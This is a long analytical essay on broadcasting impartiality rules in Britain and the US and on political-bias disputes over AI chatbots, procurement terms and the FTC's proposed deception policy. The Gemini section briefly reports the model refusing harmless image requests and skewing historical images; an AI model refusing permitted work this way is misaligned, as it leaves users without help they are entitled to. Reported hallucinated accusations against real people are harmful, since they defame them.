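Steven Barnett, a professor who advises Parliament on broadcasting, thinks Ofcom is failing to enforce the law. In *Ofcom is not doing its job on impartiality* (2026), he cites a week's analysis of GB News evening programs by two former Ofcom officials, Stewart Purvis and Chris Banatvala, which found that 39 of the 42 subjects covered were news events of the day. Barnett calls the distinction between news and current affairs contrived. Banatvala, who wrote the first version of the Code, told Mortimer that it is false (*Former Ofcom Standards Chief Condemns Watchdog's 'Two Tier' Approach to GB News*, 2026).

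Barnett also says Ofcom invented the distinction between news and current affairs. That is hard to reconcile with the 2025 judgment, in which Ofcom lost because the court separated the two more sharply than the agency had. But Ofcom could have rewritten its rule afterward and decided not to. Current affairs programs also have to be duly impartial, whoever presents them, so a one-sided program on a major controversy would break the rules even if it was classed as current affairs.

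Ofcom's new chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, added to these worries in October 2026. When an MP on a parliamentary committee suggested to him that Ofcom was too lenient, he encouraged Purvis and the journalist Alan Rusbridger to "set up a left-wing version of GB News". British law requires each service to be impartial by itself, the same position the FCC took in the WXUR case. A variety of partisan channels is a coherent but different policy, and roughly what the United States got after 1987.

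Rusbridger's side has also published evidence. More than 20 journalists reviewed 15 hours of GB News for The New World, a British magazine, and identified dozens of apparent breaches. These were the reviewers' judgments, and Ofcom had not ruled on them. Ed Davey, the leader of the Liberal Democrats, told Parliament there were hundreds.

It is unusual in Europe to let politicians present such programs. In *Politician Presenters* (Painter, 2026), 37 foreign regulators described their rules, and only those in Iceland and Malta gave examples of a serving politician presenting news or current affairs on national television. Painter took no position on whether Britain should change its rules. British politicians on the left have presented programs too. In a 2024 House of Lords debate, reported by The Press and Journal, a speaker cited an LBC radio show hosted by David Lammy, then Labour's foreign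 affairs spokesman.

Critics on the other side see a threat to free speech. Tettenborn welcomed the February 2025 ruling and accused Ofcom of a vendetta. The rule on news flashes does look fussy from this point of view, since people don't need to know a presenter's party membership to understand an urgent bulletin. But the impartiality duty has not stopped a strongly opinionated channel from growing. In evidence to the UK Parliament, GB News said that it had chosen to be regulated, and that its television service had grown by 50 percent in a year and its radio service by 40 percent. The channel's own figures don't rule out caution at other stations, and the American evidence on chilling suggests that small stations would be affected most.

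### Where politicians can and can't interfere

Ministers can't order Ofcom to find a breach. Baroness Twycross, a government minister, told the House of Lords in April 2026 that Ofcom regulates broadcasters independently by law and answers to Parliament, according to Parallel Parliament's *GB News* (2026). Ofcom also publishes its reasons when it finds a breach, so the broadcaster knows what it can challenge. GB News has brought two such challenges and won one. CBS had no published finding to challenge when it got its ombudsman.

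People who want stricter enforcement can go to court as well. In July 2026 the campaign group Good Law Project (2026) challenged Ofcom's refusal to investigate ten of the group's eleven complaints about programs on transgender issues on the channel Talk. So if Ofcom gave in to pressure from either side, it might have to justify its decision to a judge. But the courts are slow, and some of Ofcom's process is not public. Ofcom's *Complaints and investigations relating to major broadcasters* (2026), a response to a freedom of information request, explains that the law forbids the agency to disclose unpublished information about open investigations without the broadcaster's consent, unless a legal exception applies.

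Ministers have more influence over who runs the system. They appoint Ofcom's chair, and in 2021 a Conservative government restarted the selection after a panel rejected Paul Dacre, a former editor of the *Daily Mail* whom Boris Johnson reportedly wanted. Dacre later withdrew. Ministers also choose the BBC's chair, set the license fee that pays for most of its work, and negotiate the Charter it needs to continue. A government unhappy with BBC coverage can therefore put pressure on the BBC without changing the impartiality rules.

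The government can also change those rules through Parliament. In June 2026, a Labour MP urged the culture secretary to consider "reining in GB News", according to a speaker quoted in Westminster Brief's *Media Green Paper* (2026). By October the Labour government was "exploring what action to take" about MPs who work as presenters. Although a general ban would bind Labour politicians too, and most of Europe restricts the practice, it would fall mainly on GB News, which supports Labour's rivals, because about a dozen politicians besides Farage present programs there.

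## Organized campaigns alleging bias, from television to chatbots

The FCC and Ofcom both relied mainly on audience members to report unfair programs, and some of the people who complained belonged to organized campaigns. Such campaigns don't need a regulator, though. They can also work through advertisers, shareholders and politicians, so they can reach companies that have no legal duty to be balanced, including AI labs. The usual steps are:

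1. Collect examples of coverage that seems unfair.
2. Publish a count, such as the share of guests from one party.
3. Name a culprit, such as a network, an executive or a group of like-minded staff.
4. Recruit people the company can't easily ignore, usually officials or advertisers.
5. Demand a remedy, which may be a correction, a new rule, a dismissal or internal documents.

A campaign can follow all five steps and still be right. Before challenging WLBT's license in 1964, the United Church of Christ had volunteers monitor the station's programs for a week, and the station was in fact keeping Black viewers' opinions off the air. But people who collect examples for a campaign usually know what they hope to find, and they have little reason to record examples of fair treatment.

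### Agnew's speech

On November 3, 1969, President Nixon gave a televised address asking for support on Vietnam, and network commentators began analyzing it as soon as he finished. Ten days later his vice president, Spiro Agnew, attacked the commentators in a speech in Des Moines, Iowa. All three national networks carried the speech live, which The Conversation calls unprecedented for a vice president.

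Agnew (1969), in *Normality has Become the Nemesis of Network News*, complained that hostile commentators had reached Nixon's audience before it could form its own opinion. One network had invited Averell Harriman, a former negotiator in the Vietnam peace talks, to criticize the president. Agnew estimated that at least 40 million people watched network news each night, and that perhaps a dozen anchormen, commentators and producers decided what they saw. He said these men lived in Washington or New York and constantly talked to one another. He asked viewers to write to the networks and call their local stations.

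Agnew said he was not asking for censorship, but he called the networks a monopoly "sanctioned and licensed by government" and quoted that year's *Red Lion* decision. The FCC's new chairman, Dean Burch, had already phoned the networks to ask for transcripts of their commentary on Nixon's address. A network executive could reasonably take all this as a warning, although neither man had threatened a license.

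Agnew had a point about concentration, since three companies supplied nearly all national television news. His evidence of bias was much weaker. Some of it was commentators' facial expressions and tone of voice, and he did not compare favorable with unfavorable coverage. Harriman's appearance was arguably what the Fairness Doctrine called for. Nixon later called the speech a "turning point" in his presidency, according to Nieman Lab's *Nattering nabobs of news criticism* (2019). In 1973, CBS briefly gave up instant analysis, the practice Agnew had attacked.

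In her 1971 book *The News Twisters*, the journalist Edith Efron sorted what the networks had broadcast about the 1968 presidential candidates into words for and against each one. For CBS she found 320 words in favor of Nixon and about 5,300 against. Two years later Robert Stevenson and colleagues repeated the count for CBS and found no such imbalance. As with the FCC's airtime counts, the result depended on how someone sorted the material.

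### Groups that monitor the media

Reed Irvine, an economist at the Federal Reserve, founded Accuracy in Media in 1969 to fight what he saw as liberal bias. His group filed the complaint about NBC's documentary on private pensions. The FCC agreed with the group in 1973, but a federal appeals court sided with NBC the next year. Irvine also bought shares in media companies so he could question executives at annual meetings, a tactic that didn't depend on the Fairness Doctrine.

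L. Brent Bozell III founded the Media Research Center in 1987, the year the FCC abolished the fairness doctrine. The center records news programs, counts what it considers liberal slant and publicizes the results, and it now does the same with chatbots.

Liberal and left-wing critics have their own groups. Fairness and Accuracy in Reporting (FAIR), founded in 1986, studied 865 editions of ABC's *Nightline*. It reported in 1989 that 92 percent of the American guests were white, 89 percent were men, and 80 percent were professionals, officials or corporate representatives. The host, Ted Koppel, answered that he wanted to question the people who ran the country. Readers of the study still had to judge for themselves which guests the program should have invited.

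Media Matters, which the former conservative journalist David Brock founded in 2004, often directs its campaigns at advertisers. In November 2023 it published screenshots of large companies' advertisements next to pro-Nazi posts on X, and IBM, Apple and others stopped advertising there. X sued, arguing that the group had set up its account to produce pairings that almost no real user would see. The screenshots were genuine, but they could not show how often such pairings appeared. Missouri's Republican attorney general, Andrew Bailey, took X's side and investigated Media Matters until a federal judge blocked him in 2024. In 2025 Bailey based his own complaint about bias on a few chatbot answers.

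### What a feeling of bias can prove

In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), the psychologists Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed 144 Stanford students the same six television news segments about the 1982 massacre in two Beirut refugee camps by a militia allied with Israel. The students rated the coverage from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in its favor). Pro-Israeli students gave it an average of 2.9 and pro-Arab students 6.7.

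The two groups even disagreed about what they had watched. Pro-Israeli students thought that 57 percent of the references to Israel had been unfavorable, while pro-Arab students thought 26 percent had. Each group expected the coverage to turn neutral viewers against its side. The partisans who knew most about the subject tended to see the most bias.

So a complaint can be sincere and well informed without being good evidence of slant. But the experiment didn't show that the coverage was fair, and the neutral students thought it leaned somewhat against Israel, rating it 3.8 on average. Editors are also wrong to conclude that they must be doing something right because both sides complain, since partisans on both sides may complain about coverage that clearly favors one of them.

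In *Elite Cues and Media Bias in Presidential Campaigns* (1999), Mark Watts and colleagues compared public beliefs about media bias with the coverage itself. Over the 1988, 1992 and 1996 campaigns, more and more Americans came to believe that the news media had a liberal bias. The researchers used a computer to classify how favorable the coverage was to each candidate, and found it fairly balanced between the parties. The public's belief instead tracked how often the news reported accusations of bias, most of which came from conservatives.

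The result covers only three elections, and a measure of tone can miss bias in which stories editors choose. Still, it suggests that a campaign can create some of the distrust it then cites as evidence. Some politicians have also complained for tactical reasons. Rich Bond, the Republican Party chairman in 1992, compared the party's criticism of the press to a coach's attempt to "work the refs" so they go easier on his team next time.

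The number of complaints is therefore weak evidence of whether a company is biased. But anyone can take a specific example and check whether the program or model produced those words, whether they are false, how often this happens, and whether the other side would have received the same treatment.

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes research in which Republicans and Democrats both perceived a left-leaning slant in the models' answers, whereas the Stanford students saw bias in opposite directions. This agreement across parties is also a reason to take complaints about chatbots more seriously than the Stanford experiment would suggest.

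### Facebook's Trending Topics

Until 2018 Facebook showed users a short list of popular news subjects called Trending Topics. In May 2016 the technology site Gizmodo quoted a former contractor who said the list's editors had routinely left out stories of interest to conservatives. Senator John Thune, the Republican chairman of the committee that oversees the industry, demanded an explanation, and Mark Zuckerberg invited prominent conservatives to a meeting.

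Facebook's internal review found that editors had approved liberal and conservative topics at virtually the same rate, though the company could not rule out isolated abuses by editors. Facebook stopped using a list of mostly mainstream news outlets to judge which stories mattered. In August it dismissed the editors, whom conservatives had suspected of bias, and left more of the work to software, which removed some of the fact-checking. Within days the trending topics list promoted a false story that Fox News had fired the host Megyn Kelly for supporting Hillary Clinton.

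In 2018, Facebook ordered an outside review led by Jon Kyl, a former Republican senator. Kyl's team interviewed 133 conservative politicians, groups and individuals and published a summary of their concerns in 2019. The team did not test whether Facebook treated conservatives worse. In response to one complaint, Facebook relaxed its ban on advertisements that showed medical tubes connected to a human body, because the ban had blocked some anti-abortion groups' pictures of premature babies.

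Researchers with access to better data found mixed evidence. Ferenc Huszár and colleagues (2022), several of whom worked at Twitter, found that its ranking algorithm boosted the mainstream right more than the left in six of seven countries, including the United States. That contradicts the simplest version of the conservative complaint, but it concerns ranking, not removals. Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues (2024) followed 9,000 politically active Twitter accounts and found that those that had shared a pro-Trump hashtag were 4.4 times as likely to be suspended later as those that had shared a pro-Biden one. The pro-Trump accounts had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites, even when a group of ordinary Republicans judged the quality. A politically neutral rule against misinformation could therefore have produced the gap, but the study could not show that Twitter had applied its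 rules neutrally.

The complaints continued, and the platforms changed some of the policies that conservatives disliked. In *The Chatbot Culture Wars Are Here*, Roose points to Meta ending its fact-checking program in 2025 and YouTube allowing more election denial from 2023, changes that critics saw as giving in. In September 2025, Google promised that people YouTube had removed for political speech about COVID-19 or elections could apply to return, and the House Judiciary Committee credited its own oversight. Whether or not these changes were good policy, they gave campaigners reason to think that pressure would work on the next technology too.

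### The Gemini images

The first big dispute about AI concerned a real fault. In February 2024, users discovered that Google's Gemini produced racially diverse images when asked for pictures of the American Founding Fathers or Nazi-era German soldiers. It also refused some requests for pictures of white people.

Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people and explained what had gone wrong. The company had tuned the system to show a range of people, because a user who asks for a picture of a doctor may not want only white men. But Google had failed to exclude requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts. Google began restoring the feature that August with a newer image model.

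The critics were right that the pictures were inaccurate and that Google's own choices had caused them. Many also concluded that Google wanted to rewrite history, which is harder to believe, since the pictures embarrassed the company and showing Nazi soldiers as a diverse group serves no obvious progressive cause. According to MRC Free Speech America, the Media Research Center's project on technology companies, Trump's July 2025 order on "woke AI" still cited Gemini's handling of white people almost a year and a half after Google had withdrawn the feature.

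### A question about five presidents

On June 23, 2025, researchers at the center asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. MRC Free Speech America (2025) reported that Gemini, ChatGPT and Meta AI put Trump last, while Grok and the Chinese model DeepSeek put him first. Microsoft's Copilot did not give a ranking. The published method describes a single question and does not mention repeating it.

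Some of the answers were poor. Meta AI's answer ranked Joe Biden first but included a statement that its search results had no direct information on his stance. But the question has no single correct answer, since the ranking depends on how much weight someone gives to policy toward Israel, a president's remarks, or the number of antisemitic incidents during his term. A more careful answer would have included this explanation before ranking anyone. The center, for example, treated Trump's decision to move the US embassy to Jerusalem as strong evidence in his favor.

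Missouri Attorney General Bailey soon took up the test. On July 9 his office sent letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta, and the letter to Microsoft cited the center's article in a footnote. In that letter, Bailey (2025) said that three chatbots, "including Microsoft's own Copilot", had rated Trump "dead last". This was false, because Copilot was the one that had declined. His office's *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump* named the three correctly but still accused Copilot of giving a deeply misleading answer.

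In the letters, Bailey suggested that the companies might be deceiving consumers by advertising biased products as neutral, which could violate Missouri law. He demanded internal records on how the companies chose or suppressed inputs and why the chatbots had ranked Trump unfavorably. In Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, Stanford law professor Evelyn Douek said that winning in court is often not the main goal of such letters. Internal emails can embarrass a company even if the legal claim fails. Platformer also noted that Bailey had not written to Elon Musk's xAI, whose chatbot Grok had recently called itself "MechaHitler".

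Missouri had earlier sued the Biden administration for pressing social media companies to remove posts, so the state was now doing something close to what it had objected to. According to FIRE, Missouri never sued the chatbot companies. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft either declined to comment to Platformer or did not respond, and none publicly defended its right to let a chatbot criticize the president.

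House Republicans had begun with a different accusation, that the Biden administration had pressured AI companies to censor content. In March 2025 Jim Jordan, chair of the Judiciary Committee, wrote to 16 technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies* summarizes his demand for records of contacts with the administration about suppressing content. Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration* reported that he was interested in efforts to limit "harmful bias" and "algorithmic discrimination". Officials may well have pushed the labs on these subjects, but that alone would not show that they coerced anyone or that a model's political answers changed as a result. The letters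 requested evidence, and companies had to answer them whether or not the accusation was right.

In March 2026 Jordan turned his attention to foreign governments. The House Judiciary Committee reminded ten companies, including OpenAI and xAI, that its subpoenas covered their communications with European regulators (*Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech*, 2026). By then the committee had received thousands of documents.

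### Robby Starbuck and Meta

Robby Starbuck is a conservative activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programs. He sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had falsely connected him to the January 6, 2021, riot at the Capitol (Parvini, *Robby Starbuck files defamation lawsuit against Meta*). He was at home in Tennessee that day. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global policy, publicly apologized to him.

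Starbuck and Meta settled in August 2025, and he became an adviser to the company on political bias in its AI. The false statement was a serious fault, but it did not by itself show political bias, because language models sometimes invent crimes for people of any political persuasion. In 2023, for example, an Australian mayor, Brian Hood, discovered that ChatGPT was describing him as convicted in a bribery scheme that he had helped expose. Showing that a model is biased in this way would require comparing how often it invents crimes for activists on each side. The settlement responded to a factual error with a remedy for bias. As with the ombudsman at CBS, the company brought in an outsider to look for bias although no one had established how much there was.

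Starbuck then sued Google over false claims by Gemini and its predecessor, Bard, including an invented assault conviction. A Google spokesperson said that most of the allegations concerned Bard errors that the company had dealt with in 2023, and that a creative user can get a chatbot to produce something misleading (ABA Journal, *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says*). On July 24, 2026, a Delaware judge let the case go forward without deciding whether Google was liable, according to Claims Journal (2026).

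Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, made a similar complaint in October 2025. She wrote to Google that Gemma, a small model for software developers, had invented a rape allegation against her, and she called this part of a pattern of bias against conservatives. Google removed Gemma from a website where anyone could try it but kept it available to developers. This made casual users less likely to see such falsehoods but did not reduce the model's tendency to produce them.

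### Letters from Democrats

Five state election officials, four Democrats and a Republican, came closest to showing how such a complaint should be made. After Biden left the presidential race in July 2024, Grok told users that the deadline to change the ballot had passed in several states where it had not. The officials wrote to Musk in August and asked him to send people with election questions to a nonpartisan voting website. Grok soon began directing users to Vote.gov. Because the officials could prove the error and asked for a remedy suited to it, nobody had to decide whether Grok was biased.

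Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to companies including Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI on July 23, 2025, the day Trump signed the order on "woke AI". Markey (2025) urged them to fight the order and not to change their models' political speech to please the administration. He was also an official telling companies how to handle politically sensitive output, though he made no threat and, as a member of the minority party, had little power to carry one out.

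Markey's evidence also had weaknesses. He called the claim that chatbots were biased against Trump baseless, but the studies he cited were about social media. He also wrote that platforms penalize conservatives more because conservatives share more misinformation, not because of bias. Mosleh's study, one of his sources, shows that this explanation is possible but does not rule out bias. To show that Republicans overlook slant toward their own side, Markey quoted a post generated by Grok, according to which xAI had tried to train it to appeal to the right. Starbuck's suit against Google used a similar statement generated by Gemini about its "specific and dangerous tendency" to invent things about him. Neither statement is good evidence, since a model can produce a confident account of its own training without access to the facts.

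### The campaigns of 2026

The Media Research Center and conservative news outlets regularly published examples of alleged bias in 2026, and the quality of these examples varied widely. In January the center reported that ChatGPT had denied that Charlie Kirk was assassinated. The denial was plainly wrong, but a model that doesn't search the web can make this mistake about any event that happened after its training text ends, so the error is weak evidence of political bias.

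In May Fox News asked three chatbots for the latest developments about Graham Platner, a Democratic Senate candidate in Maine. A few days earlier, it had reported offensive posts from his old Reddit account. Fox said the chatbots "largely ignored" the controversy. But according to Fox's own report, ChatGPT's answer described his old Reddit posts as back at the center of the campaign, and Gemini's mentioned scrutiny of his online past. The answers omitted the content of the posts Fox had just reported. It is fair to criticize a news summary for that, but the omission is much less serious than ignoring the controversy. Google replied that it designs Gemini to give neutral answers.

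The center had a stronger case in September. *ChatGPT Says Trump Is Greatest Threat to Democracy Since Hitler* (Pariseau, 2026) quoted OpenAI's reply that this "shouldn't happen and is not how the model is trained to behave". The company did not dispute that ChatGPT gave the answer. *OpenAI's ChatGPT pivots after previously putting Trump alongside Putin* (Flood, 2026) reported that ChatGPT answered differently after Fox News asked OpenAI about it. OpenAI may have changed something in response, or the difference may have been chance.

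On election day in November, the center asked six chatbots whether people should have to show photo identification to vote. Ruiz (2026), in *ChatGPT Is ONLY Top AI Model to Say ‘No’ to Photo ID*, objected that most Americans favor the requirement. OpenAI's own behavior policy is a better standard than public opinion, because a majority can't settle a question of values for a chatbot's users. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*, the February 2025 version required the model to represent significant viewpoints fairly "without imposing an editorial stance". If ChatGPT typically answered with a flat "no", it broke that rule, as it would have with a flat "yes".

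In October 2025 OpenAI said that its newest models showed 30 percent less political bias than earlier ones, and that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's answers showed any sign of it. MRC Free Speech America (2025) replied that its own tests still found plenty of bias. Both claims could be true. Most people ask ChatGPT about things like recipes and homework, so biased answers can be a tiny share of the total and still be common among answers to the charged questions that the center asks. The center also complained that OpenAI had signed more licensing deals with left-leaning news outlets than with right-leaning ones, but the deals alone don't show that the model's answers changed as a result.

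Other groups publish scorecards with very different winners. The Anti-Defamation League, which fights antisemitism, tested six models between August and October 2025 on how well they recognized antisemitism and other extremism. The Algemeiner's *ADL Ranks Grok as the Worst AI Chatbot at Detecting Antisemitism* reported scores of 80 for Claude and 21 for Grok. A few months earlier, the Media Research Center had praised Musk for Grok's answer about presidents and antisemitism. The League tested whether models could recognize hatred of Jews, while the Center tested how they judged Trump, so a lab that tried to satisfy one group would not necessarily satisfy the other.

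It is also unclear how much this pressure changed the models. Researchers at Brookings gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed significantly as politics in Washington shifted. Quizzes can miss smaller changes, such as a refusal to rank presidents. Officials still kept taking up the complaint of bias. On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy under which chatbot answers that reflect "ideological objectives" may violate federal consumer law (Rozen and Godoy, 2026, *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*).

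## The powers US officials can use against AI labs

The Federal Trade Commission's proposal on chatbots and "ideological objectives" relies on a law that covers nearly every company selling to American consumers. No federal agency licenses chatbots, so officials who dislike a model's politics have to use powers that Congress created for other purposes:

| Power | What triggers it | What the lab must do | What it can lose |
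|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement | selling a language model to a federal agency | accept contract terms on truthfulness and neutrality, and supply documents | the contract, plus the cost of removing the model |
| Supply-chain designation | officials decide that a supplier could expose sensitive systems to sabotage | stop supplying those systems | defense business, and possibly other customers |
| Consumer protection | a gap between what the lab tells consumers and what its product does | close the gap or disclose it | legal fees, an order restricting its business, and fines if it breaks the order |
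| Investigation | an official's suspicion | hand over records and answer questions | time, legal fees and the privacy of its internal discussions |

None of these powers lets an official dictate a particular answer. A lab that sells nothing to the government can ignore the contract terms, but it must still follow the consumer law.

### What the government asks of the models it buys

President Trump gave his reasons for the contract terms in Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). He argued that Americans will increasingly learn and get information through AI, and that a model with a built-in ideology gives them distorted facts. He called diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) one of the most destructive of these ideologies. He cited three failures without naming the companies. One model had changed the race or sex of historical figures in images. Another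 had refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but had made them for other races. A third had told a user not to "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

Trump also wrote that the government should be reluctant to regulate how privately sold AI models work, but that as a buyer it has a duty not to pay for models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideology. Procurement is the easiest of these powers to defend, because any large customer may be choosy about what it buys.

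The order tells agencies to buy only language models that developers have built according to two Unbiased AI Principles:

1. Truth-seeking. The model must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and admit uncertainty where reliable information is missing or contradictory.
2. Ideological neutrality. The model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not slant its answers toward "ideological dogmas". Developers may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments, unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

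The neutrality principle's ban on built-in judgments covers only what developers do intentionally, so it would not clearly apply to a slant that came from raters' habits. The order also lets a company comply with this principle by disclosing the model's system prompt, specifications or test results to the agency. On a literal reading, a lab could sell the government a model with a deliberate slant as long as the lab was open about it. The order does not offer this disclosure option for the truth-seeking principle.

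In memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, White House budget director Russell Vought (2025) told agencies how to apply the order. The memo repeats the order's two principles but leaves out its one example of a dogma, DEI. On paper, then, a model that slanted its answers to the right would break the rule as clearly as one that slanted them to the left.

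Agencies must ask every vendor for at least these items:

- an acceptable use policy, which explains what customers may and may not do with the model;
- a model, system or data card, which usually summarizes the training, the known risks and the test scores;
- tutorials or guides for users; and
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

These documents would reveal little about a model's politics. But an agency may ask for more if its planned use calls for it, and Vought suggested that models serving the public might. It can then request the instructions for how the model should respond when information is contradictory or open to interpretation. It can also ask what the filters block, how the model did on the vendor's own bias tests, such as matched pairs of political questions, and what the vendor changed to comply with the rules of governments other than the federal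 one, including the European Union and US states. Agencies should avoid asking for the model's weights, the numbers a lab would least want a rival to obtain.

If a model gives a bad answer, the vendor first gets a reasonable period to fix the problem. If the vendor refuses, the agency can terminate the contract for default and charge the vendor for removing the model. Agencies are also supposed to state in the contract that the requirements are material to eligibility and payment, which makes termination easier to justify.

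M-26-04 sets no minimum test score for models, and each agency decides whether a model complies. The FCC also judged fairness case by case, but it could explain its decisions in published rulings that later complainants and stations could cite. The memo does not require agencies to publish vendors' documents or users' reports. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to write the new terms into their purchasing policies and give employees a way to report violations. Since then, one agency could have applied the principles strictly and another hardly at all without the public knowing.

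The coverage also has gaps. Agencies had to add the terms to older contracts only where practicable, and at the latest before extending them. National security systems are exempt, although Vought encouraged agencies to apply the principles to them where they could. Models that an agency gets free under an open-source license and AI that a contractor happens to use for its own paperwork are also exempt.

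### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In 2026 the government did far more to Anthropic, the lab that makes Claude, than M-26-04 allows. Anthropic had a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. In the fall of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

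Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. His concern was reasonable, because elected officials, not software companies, answer for military decisions. Anthropic replied that it was not trying to make military decisions. It thought that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous killing and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

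The two sides met on February 24. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Hegseth then gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to agree, and said he would otherwise designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems. Although that label would treat Anthropic as a danger to national security, he also raised the possibility of treating the company as essential and using the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

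At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and directed every federal agency to stop using its products. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Agencies with no part in the dispute soon complied. The government's personnel office blocked Claude, the Treasury dropped it, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use it.

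On August 27 Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that officials had illegally retaliated against the company for criticizing them and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the law Hegseth had cited allowed him to exclude a supplier from certain national security systems, but not to make contractors cut all ties with it. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic, and Lin traced that distrust mainly to the company's public criticism. A senior defense official had emailed Anthropic's chief executive about the contract on March 4, a day after the formal designation, saying "we are very close here".

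Lin did not question the department's freedom to choose a different AI supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal.

Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second procurement law, and that designation survived. The government argued that Lin's ruling did not affect it because the two designations were "distinct agency actions", as quoted in MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 that Hegseth had complied with both this law and the Constitution. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of the secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao, who formed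 the majority, had suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the vendor could be enough to justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

The dispute shows how officials can use contracts as leverage, but it is a poor example of pressure over political bias. Trump called the company itself "woke", but the two sides were arguing about what the military could do with Claude, not how it answers questions on abortion or the president. If Lin is right, officials punished Anthropic for its public statements, not for anything the model wrote.

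The case does show that a lab can put much more at risk than the contract it is negotiating. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in canceled contracts. A lab arguing with an agency over the neutrality principle now has reason to consider that risk, even though M-26-04 provides only for termination and removal costs.

### When a hidden instruction counts as deception

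Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices, so it applies even to labs that have no federal contracts. In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which gave the FTC 90 days to explain how Section 5 applies to AI, and in particular to address state laws that "require alterations of the truthful outputs of AI models". The FTC released a proposed policy statement on July 1, 2026, almost four months late, according to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*. Two commissioners voted for it and none voted against it. Both were Republicans, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement*.

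The FTC argues that AI companies have told consumers, directly or by implication, that their products try to give the best answer the technology allows. It says consumers believe them, citing a figure that users accept more than 90 percent of answers without checking. On this argument, a company that secretly gives its model some other goal is selling a product that does not work as advertised. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) quotes the agency's example of a developer that "surreptitiously" trains a model to correct what the developer regards as "historical injustices" in the facts. The FTC reports that its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the policy would also serve Trump's goal of American dominance in AI.

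Consumers do have an interest here, whatever they think of DEI. *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment from the think tank FDD, treats the integrity of AI systems as a consumer protection issue. Even a detailed critique, *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026), accepts that people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know if it is pursuing objectives they would not expect.

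The FTC has used the same three-part test for deception since the 1980s. Suppose a lab advertises "complete and accurate answers", but its system prompt includes "When users ask about the minimum wage, leave out studies that found job losses." A subscriber asks what economists have found about minimum wages and employment, and gets only the studies that didn't find job losses.

1. Did the company make a claim, leave something out or do something relevant to the consumer? Yes. It promised complete answers and did not mention the instruction.
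2. Was this likely to mislead a reasonable consumer? Yes. The subscriber can't see the system prompt and would take the list for a fair summary of the research.
3. Was it material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer decides? Almost certainly. The promise concerns the main thing the product does, and the FTC presumes that express claims like this one are material.

The lab's motive would not matter. An instruction to leave out the studies that found no job losses would be just as deceptive.

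Small changes to the facts can change the result:

| Change to the example | Likely result under the proposal |
|---|---|
| The advertisement only calls the chatbot "your thinking partner" | deceptive in the FTC's view, but harder to prove |
| A notice beside the chat box describes the instruction | probably lawful |
| The notice appears only in the terms of service | probably still deceptive |
| There is no instruction, and the model misses the studies because of its technical limits | generally outside the proposal |
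| The lab added the instruction to comply with a state law | still deceptive |

The FTC's theory is far from a fairness doctrine because, under its proposal, a lab could sell an openly partisan chatbot with a visible notice, provided its customers understood what they were getting. A broadcast station that announced its bias still had to air opposing views. The agency wants the notice to be prominent and lasting enough to change what people expect. It is not obvious what a notice would say about a long behavior policy that affects thousands of subjects, or how often users would need to see it.

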